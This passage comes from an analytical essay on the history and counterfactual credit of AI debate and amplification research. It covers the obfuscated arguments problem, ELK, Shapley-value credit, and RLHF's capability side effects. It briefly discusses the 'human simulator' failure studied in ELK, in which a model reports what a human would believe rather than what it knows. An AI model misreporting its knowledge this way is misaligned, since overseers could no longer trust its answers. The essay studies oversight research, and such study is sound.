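The surest route may be for researchers to become decision-makers. Irving and Pfau were on the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, which ran the £30 million Alignment Project. In 2026 they helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it will also give some of its money to other alignment researchers. Whatever Irving and Pfau learned from debate can now affect which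 projects go ahead. That supports the third premise, but it doesn't show that they choose better projects than they would have if they hadn't worked on debate.

On the fourth premise, better understanding might even make decisions worse. In an online exchange with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, one critic argued that work on methods like debate may reduce people's sense of danger more than it reduces the danger. Careful developers might then move faster or stop pushing for stronger safeguards. Shah replied that the same argument would count against most safety work in other fields, where engineers seldom worried about this effect and still made things safer. He also thought companies would move at nearly the same speed if all such research stopped. The critic answered that AI is unusual because people can build it without understanding it, so they are more likely to misjudge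 what a partial fix has achieved.

Neither of them had measurements. But the critic's worry applies mainly to research that makes a method look ready for use, and much less to a finding like the obfuscated arguments problem, which gave people a reason to trust debate less.

Clearer ideas can also help people build more powerful AI. Soares contrasts two kinds of insight. Interval arithmetic tracks upper and lower bounds on a computer's rounding errors, so it makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster. Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. It is hard to know in advance which kind a new insight will be. Rice and Manheim report that the researcher Wei Dai gave this kind of risk as a reason for giving up decision theory.

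The last premise concerns timing. Soares expected some confusions to clear up only after others had, which limits how much extra staff can speed up the research. In its launch post, Resolution, then called Sequent, warned that superintelligent AI might arrive within the next few years. That timeline is a serious problem for developing a general theory of agency. Debate research had more time, since Barnes and Christiano published their warning almost six years before Google DeepMind reported its debate training runs.

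### Claims made before the results

Clarity is hard to measure. Soares conceded that outsiders would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly from abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. He also noticed that a clarified idea tends to sound obvious once stated, which makes it hard to present as an achievement. Bowkis and colleagues call many alignment research tasks "fuzzy", meaning that they lack clear criteria for success and that human judgement of them is systematically flawed. Researchers can't rely on their own feeling of insight either, and Shimi recommends being extremely suspicious of it.

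What researchers said beforehand is the best evidence of whether understanding was their goal, since any failed project can claim that afterwards. While Ought was running its experiments on checking arguments, Christiano wrote that he hoped to have the method working well before AI systems were capable enough to take part, and that he expected to learn enough along the way to revise the scheme substantially or reject it. He also thought that knowing how to delegate hard, open-ended questions would be good for society even apart from AI, though he wouldn't have made it his top priority for that reason. Christiano was a donor to Ought and sat on its board, so he had an interest in saying the work was valuable. But he did name rejection as a possible outcome in advance, and Evans likewise described the goal as learning whether amplification and debate were viable.

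Resolution's announcement is vaguer. Resolution says the money is meant to speed up progress towards more reliable alignment, "or to find evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard". Almost any result would fit that description. The announcement would be more informative if it named the obstacles that would lead Resolution to drop a particular line of work.

Some researchers look directly for obstacles to alignment. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* proves lower bounds on how much agents must communicate before they approximately agree about many objectives. The stated reason is that "we don't really know how hard alignment is". Such a theorem could clarify thinking without leading to any product, because a lower bound rules out every method that uses fewer resources, provided its model fits the real problem.

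### How clarification would show

If research has clarified something, people should behave differently afterwards. They might abandon a plan, which is good evidence because they lose something by doing so. Experts might become able to say what would change their minds, or a vague dispute might become one that an experiment could settle.

The obfuscated arguments problem meets these standards well. Barnes and Christiano concluded that many important decisions rest on more than debate can verify. They saw two ways forward, one of which was to find reasons to trust what a model has learned from its data. They thought machine learning experiments or theory would be a better way to study that than more trials with human debaters, and both left the project. They explained their reasons in writing at the time, which helps rule out unrelated ones such as boredom or a new job. The main weakness of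 this example is that they had done the research themselves, so their decision is little evidence that the idea persuaded anyone else.

Experts can also now say what their confidence in debate depends on. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, gives a structured argument that a system trained with debate would be safe. It sets out the argument's assumptions and the research still needed to support them, so a critic can point to the assumption that seems false.

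The dispute remains unsettled, but it has become more precise. In 2018 the question was whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Theorists can now ask how often correct answers have arguments that survive a few mistakes, and researchers could in principle count such cases. Irving has said he wants new datasets designed to expose obfuscated arguments.

ELK is a more doubtful case. It easily passes one test, because ARC's researchers specified that a single coherent counterexample would make them give up a strategy, and they discarded many strategies this way. But they or the contest entrants had invented most of these strategies for the purpose, so they were easy to give up.

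It is also unclear whether ELK made its central dispute testable. The experiments with planted secrets don't cover ARC's hard case, and researchers still have no agreed test for it. But the idea of a human simulator gave them a specific failure to look for, and Farquhar and colleagues found something like it in their Alice experiment. A developer changing a training plan because of ELK would be stronger evidence.

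## How much of the credit belongs to debate and amplification

Counterfactual credit is the difference a piece of research made compared with what would have happened without it. It can be far smaller than the research's visible influence. Suppose a developer changed a training plan because of ELK. If someone else would have given the same warning a year later, the Alignment Research Center's work brought the warning forward by one year.

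### Three ways to assign credit

The traditional rule gives all the credit to whoever had the idea first, and scientists have fought hard over who was first. *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1970), describes how Isaac Newton, as president of the Royal Society, packed the committee that judged whether he or Gottfried Leibniz had invented calculus. Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 discoveries that several people had made independently. Before 1700, 92% of these led to a serious dispute over priority, but in the first half of the twentieth century only 33% did. Merton thought disputes had become less common because scientists had come to expect that others would make the same discoveries.

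Being first doesn't show how much difference someone made. Counterfactual credit measures that directly:

credit = value of the world with the contributor − value without the contributor.

Suppose an idea is worth 100 points, and groups A and B could each have found it alone. Without A, B would still have found it, so A gets zero credit. B gets zero credit for the same reason, so nobody gets credit for the 100 points.

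The Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory, divides the whole 100 among the contributors. It considers every order in which they could arrive, one at a time, and credits each with the average of what it adds on arrival. With two contributors, A and B, whichever arrives first adds 100 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 50. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) applies this to Newton and Leibniz and gives each half the credit for calculus.

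The formula also gives a sensible answer when contributors need each other. Suppose one group poses a problem and any of three others could solve it. The poser gets 75 points and each potential solver about 8, because only the poser is hard to replace. Sempere gets the same figures for an employer with three suitable applicants. This matters for debate and ELK because much of their output was problem statements.

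But the shares depend on whom you count. If an idea needed two contributors, each gets half, and if you decide it needed four, each gets a quarter. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity that sends vaccination reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations when the government counts as one contributor, and for about 45,000 when it counts as ten. Debate's share would shrink in the same way if every mathematician who worked on interactive proofs counted separately.

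Shapley values can also be a poor guide to what to do next. Critics of Sempere's proposal describe a donor who can either help save three lives through a project that another donor is 99.9% certain to fund anyway, or save one life that nobody else will. Splitting the credit for the first project gives the donor 1.5 lives, which makes it look like the better choice, but donating to it would save only 0.003 lives on average. Counterfactual credit is therefore a better guide to what to fund, though Shapley values still suit deciding whom to thank.

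The group that first found an idea deserves zero counterfactual credit only if another group would have found it immediately. Suppose other groups would find it at random times, at an average rate of 0.5 a year. The chance that none of them has found it after t years is e^(−0.5t), which is about 37% after two years and 8% after five. The expected wait is two years, so if the idea saves other researchers ten wasted projects a year, finding it first saves about 20 projects.

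### How often do rivals turn up?

Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that the record of science holds thousands of cases in which people independently discovered the same thing. He had gone further in a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, proposing that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that only one person made. This proposal is hard to test because most rivals stop looking for a discovery once someone publishes it.

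Independent discovery seems to be rare for ordinary papers. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts to measure it and puts the rate at 2–3% of papers. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea stayed at 2–3% a year, there would be a 54–67% chance that nobody did so within 20 years. Important ideas attract more people, so their yearly chance could be higher. At 10% a year, the chance that nobody publishes the idea within 20 years falls to 12%.

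In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter reviewed about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found that 105 involved some kind of multiple effort. In 72 cases, more than one person succeeded or nearly did. He suspects that his rate is so much higher than Clancy's because his list contains only the most important inventions.

A rate of 0.5 a year means a 39% chance of a rival in any one year, about four times Clancy's figure for important ideas. That seems too high for alignment research in 2018. Christiano recalled in 2023 that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in what would go wrong afterwards. Clancy thinks ideas are most fragile when their importance becomes clear only in hindsight, since few people are looking for them.

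The field then grew, which makes long waits less likely. Suppose rivals would have appeared at a rate of 0.1 a year for the first four years and 1 a year after that. The expected wait for the first rival is about four years, compared with ten if the field had stayed small. Any such figure is open to doubt because, as Merton points out, we know who made a discovery but seldom how many people tried and failed.

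He also argued that duplicate discoveries are useful, because a discovery can go unnoticed until somebody makes it again. The obfuscated arguments problem is a good example. Irving and others had noticed years earlier that honest debaters might need too much computation, but researchers changed their plans only after Barnes and Christiano found the problem in real debates. Under a strict priority rule, Irving would get the credit for a warning that had little effect at the time.

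### Competing provers before 2018

The mathematics of debate is much older than the debate paper. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a 1981 paper by Chandra and colleagues on alternating Turing machines contained the idea of provers with unlimited computing power convincing a fast verifier. These machines are theoretical computers in which some steps succeed if any choice works and others only if every choice works, like the moves of two opponents. Interactive proofs followed in 1985, and in 1997 Feige and Kilian studied opposing provers who communicate privately with a judge.

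The closest precursor may be refereed delegation of computation, which Canetti and colleagues studied in 2013. Someone with a weak computer has two servers run the same program. If their answers differ, a referee repeatedly halves the range of steps in dispute until it finds the first step on which they disagree, then checks only that step. For a program of a million steps, this takes about 20 halvings.

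Earlier work had already shown that a weak judge can learn from two strong opponents. Irving and colleagues added the proposal to train AI systems this way, with a person as the judge instead of a fixed program. This addition matters because nobody can write a program that decides, for example, whether a contract is fair.

The debate paper came 21 years after Feige and Kilian's, but for most of that time no AI system could have argued about anything. Still, an idea can go unused for a long time when two groups of researchers rarely talk. Clancy cites the mathematician Persi Diaconis, who was stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When the Cold War ended, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

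The nearest thing to a second discovery of debate is the 2021 prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues derived from interactive proofs. One rediscovery in three years gives an estimated rate of about 0.33 a year, or an expected wait of three years. Because this estimate rests on a single event, its 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 0.01 to 1.9 a year, so the expected wait could be six months or more than a century. Anil and colleagues also knew the debate paper, so their work may not count as an independent discovery.

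### Estimates for each idea

The estimates in the table are judgements, and most could easily be wrong by one grade. High credit means the idea would probably have come at least three years later without debate and amplification. Medium means one to three years later, and low means less than one year.

| Idea | Other routes to it | Credit | Evidence that would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
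| Debate as a training method | Alternating Turing machines, competing provers, refereed delegation | Medium | A similar proposal from before 2018 |
| Obfuscated arguments problem | Theorists' interest in how much computation honest provers need | High | The same finding by people who didn't know about debate |
| Debate rules for limited debaters | Interactive proofs, refereed delegation | High | Similar rules for human judges from theorists outside the programme |
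| Rewarding steps of reasoning | Chain-of-thought prompting, demand for better mathematics models | Low | Planning notes from OpenAI that give Ought's argument as the reason |
| Keeping outcomes out of step rewards | Christiano's 2014 proposal, Uesato's 2020 paper | Low | An account by MONA's designers that starts from amplification |
| Training for legibility | Interactive proofs, adversarial training, chain-of-thought prompting | Low | Evidence that Anil and colleagues began with debate |
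| Eliciting latent knowledge | Earlier work on matching AI concepts to human ones | Medium | Similar test cases from researchers who hadn't read ARC's report |
| Using AI to align its successors | Expert iteration, recursive reward modelling | Low | An early draft of Leike's plan built on amplification |
| AI critics for human raters | Adversarial training, demand for better code | Low | Records showing that debate prompted the first critic models |

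The finding about obfuscated arguments deserves its high grade only to the extent that the problem also occurs outside debate, for example in long arguments in AI-written research. If it affected only debate, then without debate nobody would have needed the warning or the repairs, and the credit would be worth little. The rules for limited debaters are also valuable only to the extent that they apply outside debate, and fewer people outside the programme have used them.

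Debate and amplification get little credit for step rewards, mainly because of chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022. Once models were writing out their reasoning, grading the steps was a natural thing to try.

The safety argument for step rewards has a better-documented history. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* traces the idea, which it says is now also called MONA, from Ought's post to Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about AI strategy and said he got it mainly from Christiano. But its author learned only through a 7,000-word exchange of comments that Karnofsky meant something different from Ought. Ought wanted to limit hidden processing between the steps people can see. Karnofsky would let a model think unseen for five hours, as long as it had no contact with the outside world during that time and training never rewarded it for how its earlier actions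 turned out. Karnofsky's version is closer to MONA, and it could have come from Christiano's 2014 proposal without amplification.

All the other routes appear in the main study of legibility. Kirchner and colleagues compare their set-up to learning a way of verifying problems in NP, and say it can also be seen as adversarial training, in which a model improves by facing inputs designed to fool it. The solutions they wanted to make legible were chains of thought. Their work shares with debate the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it, but many other oversight methods also rely on that assumption.

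How much credit debate and amplification deserve for ELK is harder to judge. Christiano said he had come to it through the obstacles to debate and amplification, so the link is certain. But researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had also worked on a version of the problem for years, and someone might have developed it further anyway. Still, the contrast between a direct translator and a human simulator made the problem much easier to test, and nothing in the earlier work seems to have done that.

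Debate and amplification get a low grade for the idea of using AI to align its successors, in large part because the idea could also have come from expert iteration, the method behind AlphaGo Zero. Companies also had obvious reasons to automate research. Amplification gave a reason to think the successors would stay trustworthy, but later plans mostly left that argument out.

### Researchers who changed jobs

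Christiano worked on nearly every idea in the table that has a medium or high grade. Merton thought a scientific genius makes discoveries that many other scientists would eventually have made separately. On that view, several ideas would have come later without Christiano. Losing only amplification would have mattered less, because he would have spent those years on something else. Much of the credit that seems to belong to the two programmes may therefore belong to a few people.

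The people involved often changed jobs. In his 2023 account, Christiano recalls that Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 wanting to train models on human ratings first and then go further with debate. Irving started a larger team in 2018 to do this with language models. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and Leike took over when Christiano left in early 2021. The Superalignment Games team, part of Leike's later Superalignment effort, produced the prover-verifier study. Leike and two of his co-authors had left OpenAI by the time Kirchner and colleagues published it.

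Irving's move probably had the largest effect on debate itself. Google DeepMind later produced much of the theory and the 2026 training runs, and it might well have done neither without one of debate's inventors on its staff. The other moves are harder to interpret, because a company that hires an oversight researcher already wants oversight research, and the researcher brings skills and contacts as well as ideas. Leike, for example, had worked closely with Christiano, but his 2022 plan proposed a different method. Comparing drafts from before and after someone's arrival would give better evidence than a list of employers.

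### What Christiano's accounting of RLHF included

Debate and amplification may have had their most important effect through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although neither of them introduced it. In RLHF, a model trains on people's ratings of its answers. Christiano wrote in 2023 that he had worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 partly to make techniques like amplification possible, because they also require a model to learn from expensive judgements. He had hoped to have a prototype of amplification with language models by about the end of 2018.

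He thought RLHF research had been valuable because it is hard to work on deeper problems before anyone has built the basic solution. He also estimated the harm, guessing that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He expected that others would have developed RLHF anyway once it became commercially important.

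A critic replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Anthropic was the only other laboratory to have built its own RLHF system in the meantime, and it shared many of the same people. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was trained to talk directly with users, was easy to access, and appeared when most people hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well.

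He also objected that if every event had effects as large as the critic supposed, they would add up to far more than the total variation in AI investment. This is the problem of counterfactual credits that sum to too much. He later softened the objection because independent effects partly cancel out. A hundred independent events that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical variation of $100 billion (√(100 × 10²) = 100), not $1 trillion.

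The two then found they disagreed less than they had thought. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was only 2–5% of it. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer, while the critic estimated eight to 16 weeks. They still disagreed about how much of this speedup was due to RLHF. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently launched without RLHF and behaved badly, but others thought Microsoft had trained it poorly.

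Even the higher estimate is for all of ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts for only part of it. Debate and amplification would account for a smaller part still, because they were one of several motives for the work on RLHF.

Christiano found timing the most compelling argument against his own work. Most methods that build on RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3 and began to work only with later models, so researchers could have worked on something else until then. He had expected debate and splitting up tasks to become interesting with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. This also lowers the credit for proposing debate early, because a two-year lead is worth less if nobody can use the idea during those two years.

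### Side effects on capabilities

Methods for checking AI systems' work can also make the systems more capable. Step-by-step feedback made OpenAI's models better at mathematics, CriticGPT helped people find bugs, and DeepSeek's verifiers helped the company train a much stronger mathematical model. Developers can use the same methods to improve products unrelated to safety.

Debate probably deserves little of the blame for this harm, for the same reason that it deserves little of the credit for critics. Companies had strong commercial reasons to build critics and verifiers, so alternatives would have arrived quickly. The same reasoning applies to RLHF. Christiano expected others to develop it eventually, so he could claim credit only for making it available earlier. The work did good overall only if that head start helped safety more than capabilities, which he believed it did.

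Judging people by their counterfactual impact can also excuse everyone involved in a harm. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of a dangerous model, when the first release alone does 10 million points of damage. Each person's counterfactual harm is zero, because the other nine would have released the model anyway. The Shapley value assigns each person 1 million points. If several laboratories develop critics at the same time and the results turn out badly, the Shapley value would assign a share of the blame to debate researchers who contributed, even if stopping would have changed nothing.

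### What the research cost

The experiments were cheap. Ought's programming relay used about 47 hours of volunteers' time, OpenAI offered $30 an hour to honest debaters in training, and ARC paid $274,000 in its ELK contest. Salaries must have cost far more, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published separate figures for this work. Ten researchers at a full cost of $500,000 a year each would cost $25 million over five years. The UK's Alignment Project has £30 million and Resolution's grant is $160 million, though both cover much more than debate. So most of the money that debate researchers have helped to direct is recent, and most of the ideas with high grades came before it.

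In a small field, the larger loss may be the work its best researchers would otherwise have done. Barnes and Christiano spent more than a year on debates between people. Without that work, Christiano might have reached ELK sooner, but he might also have missed it, because debate's failure to bring out some kinds of knowledge led him to it.
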